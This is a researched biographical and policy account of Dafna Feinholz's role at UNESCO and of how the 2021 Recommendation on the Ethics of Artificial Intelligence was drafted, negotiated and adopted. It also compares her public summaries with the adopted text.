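# Dafna Feinholz and the drafting of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

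## Feinholz's path from bioethics to AI, and why UNESCO took up the subject

Dafna Feinholz, sometimes listed as Dafna Feinholz Klip, is a Mexican psychologist and bioethicist who works for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Since September 2009 she has headed its Bioethics and Ethics of Science section, which is part of the agency's permanent staff. Her section supported the drafting of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 states adopted on 23 November 2021. The Recommendation sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, and is not legally binding.

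Her own part in that work is less clear. The fullest biography, Global Disability Fund's *Dafna Feinholz*, credits her with a "leading role" on the Recommendation but gives no further detail. That could mean writing passages, running meetings or supervising the staff who did either. Shorter profiles, including the Council of Europe's *Dafna Feinholz* and *Dafna Feinholz Klip* from ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, share whole sentences with it. All three probably draw on one text that she or her office supplied, so their agreement is weaker evidence of her achievements than it seems.

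An undated Global Disability Fund profile lists her current titles as chief of section, as before, and acting director of UNESCO's Division of Research, Ethics and Inclusion. It describes a UNESCO recommendation on neurotechnology as still in preparation. An apparently older profile, *Dafna Feinholz*, from the European research ethics project TRUST, places her section in a Division of Youth, Ethics and Sports. She has therefore kept the same section while the division above it has changed.

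### From epidemiology to ethics committees

Feinholz earned a doctorate in research psychology in Mexico and a master's degree in bioethics at the Complutense University of Madrid. She ran the reproductive epidemiology department of Mexico's National Institute of Perinatology, which deals with health around pregnancy and birth, and then directed research and planning for the health ministry's Women and Health programme. She next became academic coordinator of the ministry's National Commission of Human Genome, and later executive director of the National Commission of Bioethics.

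Much of Feinholz's work in Mexico concerned ethics committees. A research ethics committee reviews the plan for a study on human beings before it starts. Its members ask whether the risks are justified and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to, and they can demand changes or refuse approval. A clinical bioethics committee usually sits in a hospital and advises on difficult treatment decisions, such as whether to continue life support. Feinholz drafted Mexico's first national guidelines for both kinds of committee and promoted the law that established them as separate bodies.

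A national bioethics committee is less involved in particular cases. It advises a government and informs the public. The Council of Europe reports that Feinholz helped to write the mission of Mexico's national body, which was to give society and decision makers what they need to understand ethical questions, "rather than producing decisions". She was therefore already used to advisory work when she joined UNESCO. That doesn't establish why the Recommendation is advisory, since UNESCO had been issuing non-binding texts on ethics for more than a decade before she arrived.

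She also founded FLACEIS, a Latin American forum of ethics committees in health research, and chaired it from 2000 to 2006, with support, according to TRUST, from the World Health Organization. She belonged to an international group that drafted and translated that organization's operational guidelines for ethics committees. Four years before she joined UNESCO's staff, she represented Mexico at the intergovernmental meetings on what became UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* (2005). The biographies do not record what she argued for there.

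### How UNESCO makes ethical standards

UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) provides for a General Conference, an Executive Board and a secretariat. The General Conference, the meeting of all member states, commissions and adopts UNESCO's standards. Each state has one vote, and a simple majority is enough for most decisions, according to the constitution's text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1973). The General Conference also elects the Executive Board, a smaller group that examines proposals beforehand. The secretariat, the permanent staff under a Director-General, prepares texts and meetings but does not vote.

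Alongside these organs, UNESCO has advisory bodies of independent experts, who write reports for policy makers and researchers. Feinholz oversees the staff who serve two of them, the International Bioethics Committee and the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST). The committee dates from 1993 and deals with medicine and the life sciences. The Romanian National Commission for UNESCO's *IBC newsletter* (2021) treats its creation as the start of the agency's bioethics programme. COMEST covers science and technology more widely. As an official, Feinholz works alongside the experts and the governments, so any influence she has on a standard comes through preparation: who gets which paper, how a draft reaches a meeting, and what the staff advise.

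UNESCO's standards take several legal forms. Conventions bind the states that join them, but declarations and recommendations are not binding, as the blog post *UNESCO Conventions, Declarations and Recommendations* (2005) explains in its introduction to the agency's own list. *UNESCO instruments*, by the advocacy group Right to Education Initiative, goes a little further and says states are "politically and morally obliged" to carry out recommendations. States face no penalty if they don't. In practice, recommendations differ from declarations mostly in reporting. Under UNESCO's constitution, states report to the General Conference on what they have done about recommendations and conventions, and the clause does not mention declarations. A government that ignores a recommendation can therefore at least expect to be asked to explain itself.

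UNESCO had nearly always chosen declarations, the weaker of its two non-binding forms, for bioethics. Its member states adopted declarations on the human genome in 1997, human genetic data in 2003, bioethics and human rights in 2005, and the ethics of climate change in 2017. The exception among its recent texts on science was a 2017 recommendation on science and scientific researchers, which revised an older one. The Global Disability Fund credits Feinholz with a leading role in both 2017 texts, so she had recently helped produce one of each type when UNESCO took up AI.

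Feinholz wrote in *La UNESCO y el marco ético mundial para la IA* (2024), an essay for a Mexican university magazine, that UNESCO leads the programmes that produce the only global standards on ethics in science and technology. That is true only of texts that governments have adopted. The 2005 declaration cites the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association first adopted in 1964, and the 1982 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences. Both have international reach, but neither came from states.

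### What bioethics had to lend, and where AI did not fit

The expert committee was the easiest thing to carry over from bioethics to AI, because UNESCO already had two and both had begun working on related subjects. In 2017 the International Bioethics Committee adopted a report on big data and health, and COMEST adopted one on the ethics of robotics. Late that year COMEST also took up the Internet of Things, everyday objects that collect and exchange data.

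Human rights also offered common ground for states with different moral traditions. The 2005 declaration had tied its interpretation to human rights law. Feinholz (2021) carried the idea over almost unchanged in *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, a set of slides for a meeting at the World Intellectual Property Organization. The slides call human rights "the basic common ground" and the international human rights framework a foundation for AI. Human rights have practical appeal here because governments that would argue for years about a theory of ethics have already accepted a body of human rights texts.

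Review before use is the bioethics practice that transfers least well to AI. A medical trial has a written plan, a sponsor, a known group of participants and an end date, and each participant can refuse to take part. AI often lacks several of these. In her 2024 essay, Feinholz calls AI invasive, meaning that over time it becomes part of daily life and stops being a tool that people choose to use. Consent is central to medical research ethics, but it is hard to apply when people have not made a choice, as when a bank runs a customer's loan application through an algorithm.

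AI systems also keep changing, so a committee that approves one in January may be responsible for a rather different system by June. Feinholz argues, in the slides and again in the essay, that ethical scrutiny has to continue throughout a system's life, from research through sale to the assessment of its effects, and has to include the question of how to stop using it. Medical regulators also monitor drugs for side effects long after approval, so the difference between AI and medicine here is one of degree, though it is large.

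Hospitals and universities have ethics review committees, in many countries because the law requires them, but in 2019 most software companies had nothing comparable. At a UN forum in Geneva that April, recorded in ITU's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Mei Lin Fung of the People Centered Internet, a former software developer, described engineers who see a danger in a product but are under pressure to ship it and have nowhere to take their concern. Her evidence was personal experience and a few well-known cases, including Facebook and Boeing, but the gap was real. A text addressed to governments could close it only if governments then acted on companies.

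### The COMEST study

UNESCO held meetings on AI throughout 2018, including a seminar in Paris organised by Brazil and Turkey and a forum in Benguérir, Morocco, where participants called for an AI strategy for Africa. That August, the Director-General asked COMEST for a preliminary study of the ethics of AI. COMEST set up an extended working group and brought in three outside experts, according to UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019), the paper later used to put the matter to the member states.

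Peter-Paul Verbeek summarised the result at the Geneva forum, where he spoke for COMEST. The group started from the idea that AI is "a technology of the mind" that affects how people think, how they understand the world and what they choose. Verbeek compared it with writing, which changed how memory works, and with the printing press, which he considered necessary for the scientific revolution.

The comparison with the printing press also supported UNESCO's case for taking up AI. If AI is chiefly a technology of thinking, it belongs with education, science, culture and communication, which are UNESCO's fields. On the same panel, Monique Morrow of the VETRI Foundation raised concerns about weapon systems, and Konstantinos Karachalios of the engineers' association IEEE asked what would happen if an AI linked to a nuclear response system made an error. The comparison does not help much with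 these questions of physical harm and military command. COMEST's description is a reasonable account of part of the subject, the part that its parent organisation, UNESCO, was set up to handle.

From there the group went through UNESCO's fields one by one.

- **Education.** The group asked what schooling is for if machines take over more jobs, and how people can stay critical of what an algorithm tells them. UNESCO drew practical conclusions from this: basic knowledge of AI for everyone, ethical training for engineers, and perhaps new kinds of courses and diplomas for people who will have to go on learning through life.
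- **Science.** AI unsettles what counts as understanding or explaining something. An algorithm may give a correct answer that nobody can account for, and the study called for human assessment and control where such answers feed into decisions.
- **Culture.** Verbeek mentioned the future of small languages in an age of machine translation. The study also took up the rights and pay of artists.
- **Communication.** Here the group looked at journalism and freedom of expression.

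The study offered two frames for ethical reflection, one built around the individual and one around the community. Verbeek wanted to avoid a quarrel between East and West, with companies owning everyone's data on one side and the state owning it on the other. In April 2019 COMEST hoped for a global framework that would include everybody, but the study could not show that governments with such different interests in data would agree on one.

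Sasha Rubel, the UNESCO official who chaired the Geneva panel, said that COMEST had been working with the secretariat on the subject. Since Feinholz oversees COMEST's staff support, her section very probably organised the group's work and handled its drafts. But neither Rubel's introduction nor UNESCO's account of how the study came about mentions her or her section, so they give no evidence that she contributed any of the study's ideas, including the technology-of-the-mind argument, which is COMEST's.

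### The decision of November 2019

The Executive Board discussed the study at its 206th session, in 2019, and concluded that UNESCO should prepare a standard in the form of a recommendation. Its members observed that AI was developing very fast, that systems could carry the bias of the data fed into them, and that no internationally accepted ethical framework covered all uses of the technology. Many members thought a recommendation would go beyond basic principles and shape policy, strengthening states' ability to intervene where AI affects education, science, culture or communication. They also thought its reporting procedure would let governments compare what they had tried. A declaration would have been less useful for such comparisons. The Board's recorded discussion contains no argument for a binding convention.

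The Board also worried that UNESCO would repeat what others were doing, and it asked the Director-General for a report on other organisations' AI work. The concern was fair, since the OECD, whose members were mostly rich countries, was finishing its own principles and the European Commission had an expert group at work. UNESCO took part in both efforts, as a member of the OECD's group and an observer at the Commission's. Board members also stressed the position of developing countries, where AI might widen existing gaps in technology and connectivity, and they asked for African participation in particular.

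Looking back five years later, Feinholz gives a simpler account. She writes that by 2019 regional bodies, universities, countries and companies had produced a patchwork of codes. Some put economic growth first, some innovation, some basic human rights, and the organisations behind them had few members. Member states therefore judged UNESCO the right place for a worldwide standard. Her account matches the Board's reasoning on the main point, that UNESCO could offer a wide membership that others could not. It leaves out the fear of duplication, and it comes from an official whose section gained a large project from the decision.

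The General Conference agreed at its 40th session, in November 2019. According to the Recommendation's preamble, it asked the Director-General to have a recommendation on the subject ready for the next session, in 2021. *Major progress in UNESCO’s development of a global normative instrument* (2020), from the arts councils' federation IFACCA, reports that António Guterres, then UN Secretary-General, congratulated UNESCO and called AI "a critical frontier issue for the whole UN system".

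Two years is a short time to get so many governments to agree on a text. The draft resolution before the General Conference had also called for enough face-to-face consultations between states. Within months, the pandemic made it difficult to meet in person. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) records that the Director-General's expert group began its work online in April 2020.

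## How the text was drafted, negotiated and adopted, 2020–2021

The Director-General appointed the 24 members of the expert group in March 2020, drawing them from all of UNESCO's regions. They served as independent specialists rather than government representatives. Such a group can write a coherent text quickly, but no government has agreed to any of it, and in 2021 governments reopened much of the experts' draft.

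### Six weeks for a first version

As a starting point, UNESCO's staff gave the experts a working paper dated 10 April 2020. It contained a provisional outline, tables of possible principles and policies, and three proposed "foundational values": human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. The experts could still decide the content and structure themselves. The paper has no named author, but its reference number begins with SHS/BIO, apparently for the Social and Human Sciences sector and its bioethics section, so it very probably came from Feinholz's staff.

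The group finished in early May, after about six weeks of online work. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) has six values, including all three the staff had proposed. The experts added human dignity, trustworthiness and "living in harmony".

The environment is the clearest case of staff influence. COMEST had already listed sustainability among its themes, but the staff proposed ranking the environment alongside the other two values. Their working paper argued that most sets of AI principles neglected it and that UNESCO could add something by giving it this rank. Governments kept it as one of the values in the text they approved.

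The draft shows signs of haste, such as a principle headed "For human and flourishing", which is evidently missing a word. The experts had also written the whole draft before hearing from anyone outside the group, which the next stage was meant to correct.

### 50,000 comments

UNESCO consulted the public from June to August 2020 through an online survey, which drew more than 800 responses, and eleven regional meetings with more than 500 participants. Partner organisations held workshops where citizens discussed the draft. About 500 people attended these workshops, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The Barcelona research centre CIDOB, in its *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a figure of 611 people from more than 54 countries and names the organisers as Mila and Algora Lab, both in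 Montreal.

The consultation produced more than 50,000 comments. By UNESCO's figures, they came from roughly 1,800 responses and participants, an average of nearly 30 each, so the total reflects how closely people marked up the text more than how many took part. The 24 experts then had about a month to revise the text. They could hardly have weighed every comment in that time, so somebody, most likely the secretariat, must have sorted and condensed them first.

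The revision was still substantial. The September draft reduced the values from six to four and the principles from twelve to ten, made ethical impact assessment the first policy area, and gave gender an area of its own. In May the experts had written that transparency "does not usually include sharing specific code or datasets", but in September they wrote that it may require such sharing where serious harm to human rights is foreseeable. Singapore later objected that the clause did not specify who would receive the code and that it could endanger privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity, but the other states kept it.

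### Two months in the secretariat

Member states received the September draft with a request for written comments by the end of the year. Forty-eight member states, about a quarter of the membership, and two observers replied. The secretariat spent January and February 2021 working their proposals into the text. According to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021), it sent the revised draft to governments in March, about a month before the negotiation began.

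The staff had more influence on the wording in those two months than at any other stage. The experts had delivered their draft, the governments had not yet met, and the staff chose between conflicting proposals. The secretariat could have printed all the proposals side by side and let the governments choose when they met. That would have given the staff less power, but a text with 48 governments' changes in it would have been almost unreadable.

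Some decisions are now hard to trace. UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which governments approved that June, differs from the September draft in ways that the official account of the negotiation does not explain. The September draft included a request that states "develop and implement an international legal framework" for cooperation on AI, which the June text's section on international cooperation omits. The June text also states that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, which the September draft did not mention. Either change could have come from the secretariat's revision, probably at some government's request, or from the negotiation itself.

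### A slow April and a busy June

The intergovernmental meeting took place online in two sessions. About 300 people took part, representing 102 member states and 49 observers, including the United States, which was not then a member. Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait chaired the meeting, and Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia was rapporteur. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) is the main source for what happened.

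At the first session, from 26 to 30 April, states got through only about 25 of the draft's 141 paragraphs and left several of those in square brackets, the usual mark of text not yet agreed. They disagreed, for example, over whether AI systems are "technological" or "socio-technological", and eventually deleted the adjective.

Another change concerned the list of grounds on which nobody should suffer discrimination. Both of the experts' drafts named sexual orientation, and the September draft also named gender identity. The list that governments approved names neither. It adds race, colour and descent, and ends with "any other grounds", which a government can interpret as broadly or narrowly as it likes. UNESCO's rapporteur does not record who wanted the change, but it was probably one of the larger concessions made to reach consensus.

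To speed things up, Al Mulla proposed four criteria, and the states accepted them. The meeting would discuss an amendment only if it

1. mattered greatly to the countries concerned,
2. dealt with the substance of the text,
3. preserved the effectiveness of a non-binding instrument, and
4. did not repeat an earlier debate, duplicate another passage or merely polish the style.

The third criterion, that changes should not weaken the text, mattered most. A non-binding text has little force beyond its wording, so each added exception weakens it more than it would weaken a treaty. When Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data, a large majority refused, partly because states had already agreed to this criterion. Whether a change weakens the text is also a matter of judgement, and the criterion favoured those who liked the draft as it stood.

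UNESCO had planned a June session from the start, according to a notice titled *Intergovernmental Meeting related to the draft Recommendation on the Ethics*. Slow progress in April led to a round of consultations between the two sessions. Over 12 days and more than 40 hours, 130 experts from 70 countries went through paragraphs 26 to 134 and more than 300 amendments. Some paragraphs took hours. Delegates often withdrew proposals that found no support.

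Only the full meeting, not these consultations, could make decisions, and a state could ask it to reopen a point. In practice the meeting approved most of the paragraphs unchanged, so the 30 or so countries that attended it but not the consultations had less say over the wording. A state that lost an argument could have its objection written into the rapporteur's report. This required no concession from the majority and let the state show people at home that it had objected, which helps to explain how so many disputes ended in "consensus".

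### Legal personality

Legal personality is the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and be sued. From their first draft onwards, the experts opposed giving it to AI systems, and the sentence "AI systems should not be given legal personality themselves" in UNESCO's September draft stayed unchanged. Most states saw this ban as a safeguard for human oversight. If a system could be liable, the company behind it might try to pass the blame to something that has no money and cannot be punished.

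Japan, which paid for the June session and had helped to fund the drafting, asked the others not to rule out legal personality for AI systems. It pointed out that there was no international consensus and that the question might matter in future. The staff's working paper offered some indirect support, since its passage on the environment mentioned that New Zealand had recognised a river as a legal entity. The others kept the sentence ruling out legal personality, and UNESCO's rapporteur noted Japan's comment. The Recommendation does not bind states, so Japan remains free to legislate as it likes. Its objection was mostly that the first global text would make the question seem settled.

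### Which things are rights

Some governments wanted the text to use the word "right" only for rights recognized in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Privacy qualified, but the United Kingdom and Singapore would have preferred the Declaration's own wording, which protects people from "arbitrary interference" and so implies that some interference is acceptable.

Access to information was no longer called a right in UNESCO's June text. In September the experts had written that people "have the right to be aware" when an algorithm is the basis for a decision. The June wording was that people "should be fully informed". The "right of access to information" became "access to information", and in the section on data policy the rights to see and erase one's personal data became an "ability".

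The change matters because a right gives a person a claim against someone, while "should" only advises whoever holds the information. But the paragraph also now covers decisions that an algorithm only informs. Under it, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and have the option of putting their case to a staff member who can correct it. A government that followed the June wording would do more for its citizens than under the September wording, although they would have a weaker basis for demanding it.

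### Ethics and human rights law

The dispute over ethics and law concerned the purpose of the Recommendation itself. Global Partners Digital (GPD), an organisation that works on human rights in digital policy, set out the objection on 30 April 2021, the last day of the first session. GPD's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) argues that human rights law, which states around the world recognise, already covers most of the harm AI does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. In GPD's view, a separate ethical framework suggests that the law is not enough, and some governments would welcome that suggestion because "ethical values" are vague and can be read in ways that let governments avoid their obligations.

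The experts' drafts had given some ground for this worry. The September preamble said that ethical values could "powerfully shape" legal norms and offer guidance where norms were unclear or did not yet exist. Several governments feared this could be read as saying that human rights were no longer fit for purpose. The chair of the expert group's bureau told the meeting that nobody intended to replace law, and that ethical reflection helps people understand the issues. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher who speaks as one of the Recommendation's drafters, later made a similar case in TUM IEAI's *Reflections on AI*, an interview with an ethics institute in Munich. She described AI ethics as a tool that gives the first warning of human rights violations.

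The states were not satisfied with assurances and, according to UNESCO's rapporteur, insisted on a clear hierarchy with human rights law at the top. The preamble now says that ethical values "can help develop and implement" policies and legal norms. In the next paragraph, "harmonizing" legal norms on AI became "developing" norms "in full respect of international law".

GPD's suspicion was plausible, given a related dispute. Under one paragraph of UNESCO's text, states should take local custom and religion into account, but human rights are universal and have "precedence". Iran and Russia asked the meeting to delete the reference to precedence, and the others refused. Without that reference, a government could have cited the Recommendation in support of putting custom ahead of human rights.

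In August, GPD published a second article with the same main title, *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021). GPD found the final text more clearly grounded in human rights and welcomed the sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance. It still objected to undefined terms such as "quality of life" and "just" societies, which governments had not changed.

GPD also wanted stronger language on human control. In April it had complained that the draft required a final human decision only in matters of life and death, and argued that criminal sentencing needed one too. In August it called the new rule that life-and-death decisions "should not be ceded to AI systems" too weak. This was a little unfair, because UNESCO's June text also calls for a final human decision where the effects are "irreversible or difficult to reverse", which would seem to cover a prison sentence. GPD had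 also complained in April that listing about 100 policy recommendations with no order of priority would make the important ones hard to find. This had little visible effect, and the final text still has eleven policy areas.

### Russia and the assessment tools

Under the draft, UNESCO would develop a readiness assessment for countries and an ethical impact assessment for AI systems after the Recommendation was adopted. Russia wanted both to be available only "upon request". It also thought that evaluation was not UNESCO's role and that such a long section on monitoring was premature for such a new subject. Part of its case was reasonable, since nobody had tried either tool in 2021 and an agency that designs a test for governments gains some power over them.

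Russia made its proposals late, and Al Mulla ruled that the meeting could reopen only amendments already submitted. Many states also disagreed with Russia. The meeting then asked the secretariat to speak, and Gabriela Ramos, the Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, answered that practical tools were part of UNESCO's mandate and that the organization had done similar work for earlier standards.

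The consultations had already given Russia part of what it wanted. The September draft said UNESCO would help "Member States" assess their readiness, which by June had become "interested Member States". The "globally accepted" method for ethical impact assessment had also become "a UNESCO methodology". UNESCO can therefore assess only countries that agree to it, which allows those with the most to hide to decline.

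Russia also proposed that states should apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this was obvious in a non-binding text, but they accepted it. The phrase changes nothing legally, but it is politically useful to a reluctant government, which can quote it. In the last debate, on the duties of companies, other states used it as a reason not to soften the text much further, which Russia may not have wanted.

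### Ubuntu or harmony

The fourth value in the final text is "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". One of two accounts of its origin is in UNESCO's official report. When the United Kingdom asked for the source of one of the paragraphs on this value, the report named Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which people are human through other people, and cited three African scholars.

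The other account, a Chinese one, appears in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022), which takes it from another author, Tian. In this account, Zeng Yi, a member of the expert group and leading author of the *Beijing AI Principles*, proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value. Some representatives would not accept the word "harmony" or the phrase "a community with a shared future for mankind", so the value got its present name.

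Judging by the drafts, both accounts seem partly right. The May version called the value "living in harmony", which fits Zeng's proposal, and the staff had not suggested it as a foundational value in their working paper. The text under that heading included the idea that every human "belongs to a greater whole", which fits Ubuntu and is in the paragraph the British asked about. The value probably drew on both traditions from the beginning. By June 2021, the word "harmony" had been removed from all three of the value's paragraphs.

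A smaller change, which left machines out of the passage on coexistence, may matter more. Zeng's idea of symbiosis included AI itself, which he thought might one day become a moral agent. In September the experts wrote of coexistence between "humans, non-humans, and the natural environment", and a machine could count as a non-human. The June text says "other living beings" instead. Zhu regards the surviving passage as a sign of growing Chinese influence. That is fair for the relation between people and nature, but the passage omits the more unusual half of Zeng's proposal, the inclusion of AI.

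### Adoption and credit

Governments approved the text on 25 June 2021, and the General Conference adopted it on 23 November. The Recommendation gets its standing from the 193 states that adopted it, the number UNESCO usually cites. A much smaller group shaped its wording. Only 48 states had sent written comments, 70 had joined the consultations and 102 had attended the negotiation.

The documents describe the staff's part in the work only briefly. UNESCO's September draft states that the Assistant Director-General and the Bioethics and Ethics of Science Section "supported" the expert group. UNESCO's rapporteur credits the Assistant Director-General "and her team" with support during the negotiation, without naming the section. Neither names Feinholz, and the notice of the 2021 meeting lists Irakli Khodeli as the contact.

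Ramos spoke publicly for the secretariat during the negotiation. She defended the assessment tools and answered a question about UNESCO's own committees. States were cutting long lists of organisations from the text, but after her clarification they kept COMEST, the International Bioethics Committee and its intergovernmental counterpart. This outcome suited Feinholz's section, which serves the first two, whoever prepared the answer. The section's strongest claim to influence is its earlier work on the working paper of April 2020 and probably on the revision of early 2021. It is unknown how much of either was Feinholz's own work.

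In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or alter activity in the nervous system. Like the AI text, it had gone from an expert group through a public consultation to a negotiation between governments, and Feinholz presented the two as similar in structure. States had again chosen a recommendation, although for bioethics they had nearly always settled for a declaration.

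## What Feinholz says the Recommendation requires, compared with the text

Feinholz has explained the Recommendation under her own name at least three times: in the slides of September 2021, two months before its adoption; in the Mexican magazine essay of 2024; and at a session on ethics and new technologies that she moderated in Geneva in July 2025. Her plainest statement about her own part in the work is in the Geneva transcript, in Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C10* (2025), where she said she had been "leading the process of the elaboration" of the Recommendation. That fits an official who ran the staff side of the drafting, but it is her own description and doesn't show which passages she influenced.

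### Her case for ethics

Feinholz begins by claiming that no technology is neutral. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, reflects somebody's idea of a good employee, even if nobody at the company ever discussed it. Her slides describe ethics as a way to bring such hidden values into the open, which lets people argue about them.

Making values explicit does not show which ones are right. The designers of a system for tracking dissidents could state their values openly. Feinholz relies on human rights to determine which values are right, so ethics is mainly a matter of applying those rights to new cases. But rights and principles can conflict. For example, if a bank explains in detail how its system judged one customer, it may reveal data about others. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) does not rank its principles for such conflicts. Paragraph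 11 prescribes a "contextual assessment" that takes proportionality into account, and any limit on a human right needs a lawful basis.

She also argues that ethical frameworks give guidance where regulation does not or cannot exist. If a law is only late, ethics matters less once the law arrives, as it did in the European Union with the AI Act of 2024. But the need for ethics is permanent where no law could settle the question. In Geneva Feinholz defended this permanent need, saying that there would always be dilemmas and that the answers "will never be always in the law". Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist on her panel who runs a neurotechnology company, described the dilemma from the business side, saying he feels that he should be free to do anything the law does not forbid, although some of it could be unethical.

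Feinholz concludes in her essay that people deciding whether to use AI should ask who needs the system, whom it benefits and whom it harms. If AI is necessary and there is no other solution, she wants ethical scrutiny to continue throughout the system's life.

That last-resort rule is stricter than the text governments adopted, though it would be a defensible policy. Under paragraph 26, whoever uses AI should justify the choice by showing that the method suits a legitimate aim, is proportionate to it and has a rigorous scientific basis. A hospital could meet that test with a system that reads scans better than its current method, without showing that nothing else would work. Other paragraphs encourage governments to use AI, for instance in museums, public health and access to information.

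In Geneva she added that some people may not want to take part in a technology, which is hard to respect when it is as pervasive as AI. The text partly addresses this in paragraph 127, under which users should be able to tell when an AI system is imitating a human or an animal, refuse to deal with it and ask for a person. That would help someone talking to a chatbot, but someone whose loan application an algorithm rejects without any conversation would have to rely on the separate provisions about notice and review.

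### What the Recommendation contains

The Recommendation has 141 paragraphs. Its four values are human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. The values serve as ideals, and ten principles make them more concrete: proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; and governance that involves many parties and adapts to change.

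More than half of the text, 81 paragraphs, is advice in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, economy and labour, and health and social well-being. Some of the advice is specific. A company from a country with ethical standards on AI should follow them when it exports to a country that has none. Governments should examine their tax systems, and change them if needed, to counteract unemployment from automation. They should also work with technology companies so that recommendation algorithms make local culture easier to find.

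### Her summary and the wording

In the slides, Feinholz listed "strong language" among the things that made the draft unique. The adopted text does contain strong language, but it uses "must" mostly where the law already binds states or companies, as in the sentences on respecting human rights and privacy, and "should" for nearly everything new.

In the 2024 essay, Feinholz often writes *debe* ("must") where UNESCO's official Spanish version has *debería* ("should"). Some loss of nuance is natural when fitting a long document into a few magazine pages, but her readers would expect a more demanding text than the one governments adopted.

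Feinholz's account differs most from the text on ethics officers. She writes that independent ethics officers must supervise AI systems in the private sector. Under paragraph 58, governments should encourage companies "to consider adding" such an officer "or some other mechanism", so a company that considered the idea and rejected it would still have followed the paragraph.

On surveillance, she writes that the Recommendation calls for a ban on using AI to monitor populations. Paragraph 26 states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". This is about as firm as UNESCO's text gets, and her summary is close to its spirit. But the text doesn't define mass surveillance, and none of the policy paragraphs calls for a law against it. The closest provision to a legal ban is paragraph 57, under which public authorities should prohibit a system that would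 violate the state's human rights obligations. The authority makes that assessment itself, so a government with cameras on every street could decide that its system was lawful policing.

Feinholz is right about the substance of notice and redress, though she understates the scope of notice. She writes that those responsible are obliged to tell people when an AI took a decision affecting them. The text again uses "should", but it also covers decisions that an algorithm only informed. On redress, she writes that people who suffer harm must have access to a remedy. Paragraph 55 is more detailed, stating that governments should investigate harms and enact "strong enforcement mechanisms". A victim would still need a national law to sue under, because the Recommendation itself creates no legal claim.

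She also writes that humans are always responsible, above all for decisions that involve life and death or have irreversible effects, such as a wrong diagnosis or an unjust sentence. The text supports her on responsibility, since it states that an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability" and should not have legal personality. But the responsible party may be a company, so a victim may not find an individual to blame.

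Being responsible for a decision is also different from making it. Paragraph 36 says that "as a rule" people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI, which leaves room for exceptions. The paragraph on medicine is stricter and says a human should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. The text has only general safeguards and the principle of human oversight for courts. Her example of an unjust court sentence therefore depends on the wider clause about decisions that are hard to reverse.

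Feinholz says that the text recommends funds to secure parity between men and women. It does recommend that governments set aside public money, but for the looser purpose of "gender-responsive schemes". It also recommends that they adopt policies that aim at balanced participation in AI research. It sets no figure or deadline for either.

Feinholz seems to misapply a phrase when she describes a method for assessing AI systems *ex ante* and *ex post* (before and after the event). In paragraph 131, that phrase applies to governments' policies on AI ethics. The ethical impact assessment does cover systems before and during use, so she may have merged the two. She also mentions a method for ensuring that AI meets all ethical and safety requirements before it goes on sale. Paragraph 51 is narrower: developers and other parties involved should test a system before release if it poses a potential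 risk to human rights.

In her slides, Feinholz lists strategies for balancing privacy against the collection of metadata (data about data, such as the time and place of a phone call). The adopted text does not mention metadata, so the line is probably left over from an earlier draft.

### The risks she names

Most of the dangers in Feinholz's essay come from data and how people use it. She starts with the pandemic, when AI produced some of the first alerts about the virus. People then wondered who would keep the data, for how long, and whether the same technology might later measure the concentration of students and employees. She goes on to disinformation, echo chambers, the manipulation of elections and the surveillance of individuals and communities. One of her better points is that personalisation narrows the choice of culture and goods for people who have access to it, while those without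 access fall further behind.

In one of her examples of bias, doctors predict heart attacks in women from men's records. Adding more men's records will not help, because women's symptoms differ. She sees the same danger in loans, hiring, promotion and court verdicts, and asks whether teams of programmers are diverse enough to avoid it. A diverse team might notice the gap in the heart records sooner, but it would still have to collect the missing data.

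Feinholz had raised much of this before COMEST finished its study. In The UNESCO Courier (2018), she and her colleague Tee Wee Ang wrote about privacy, biased data and the possibility that the companies building AI have different ethics from society. They set aside artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do the full range of human mental tasks, because there was no agreement that it was feasible.

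By 2024 she was warning readers against treating AI as an intelligent being. She writes that AI systems are very sophisticated programs and that robots in human form encourage the confusion. She says people should learn about the real risks instead of giving machines human traits. Her view has support in paragraph 128 of the Recommendation, which advises governments to raise awareness of the tendency to humanize AI, including in the language people use about it.

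The warning is sound, but a program doesn't have to be a being to do difficult things or cause harm. By late 2026 people were using AI systems to write software and prove mathematical theorems. "Very sophisticated programs" still describes them, but gives a reader little idea of what they can do.

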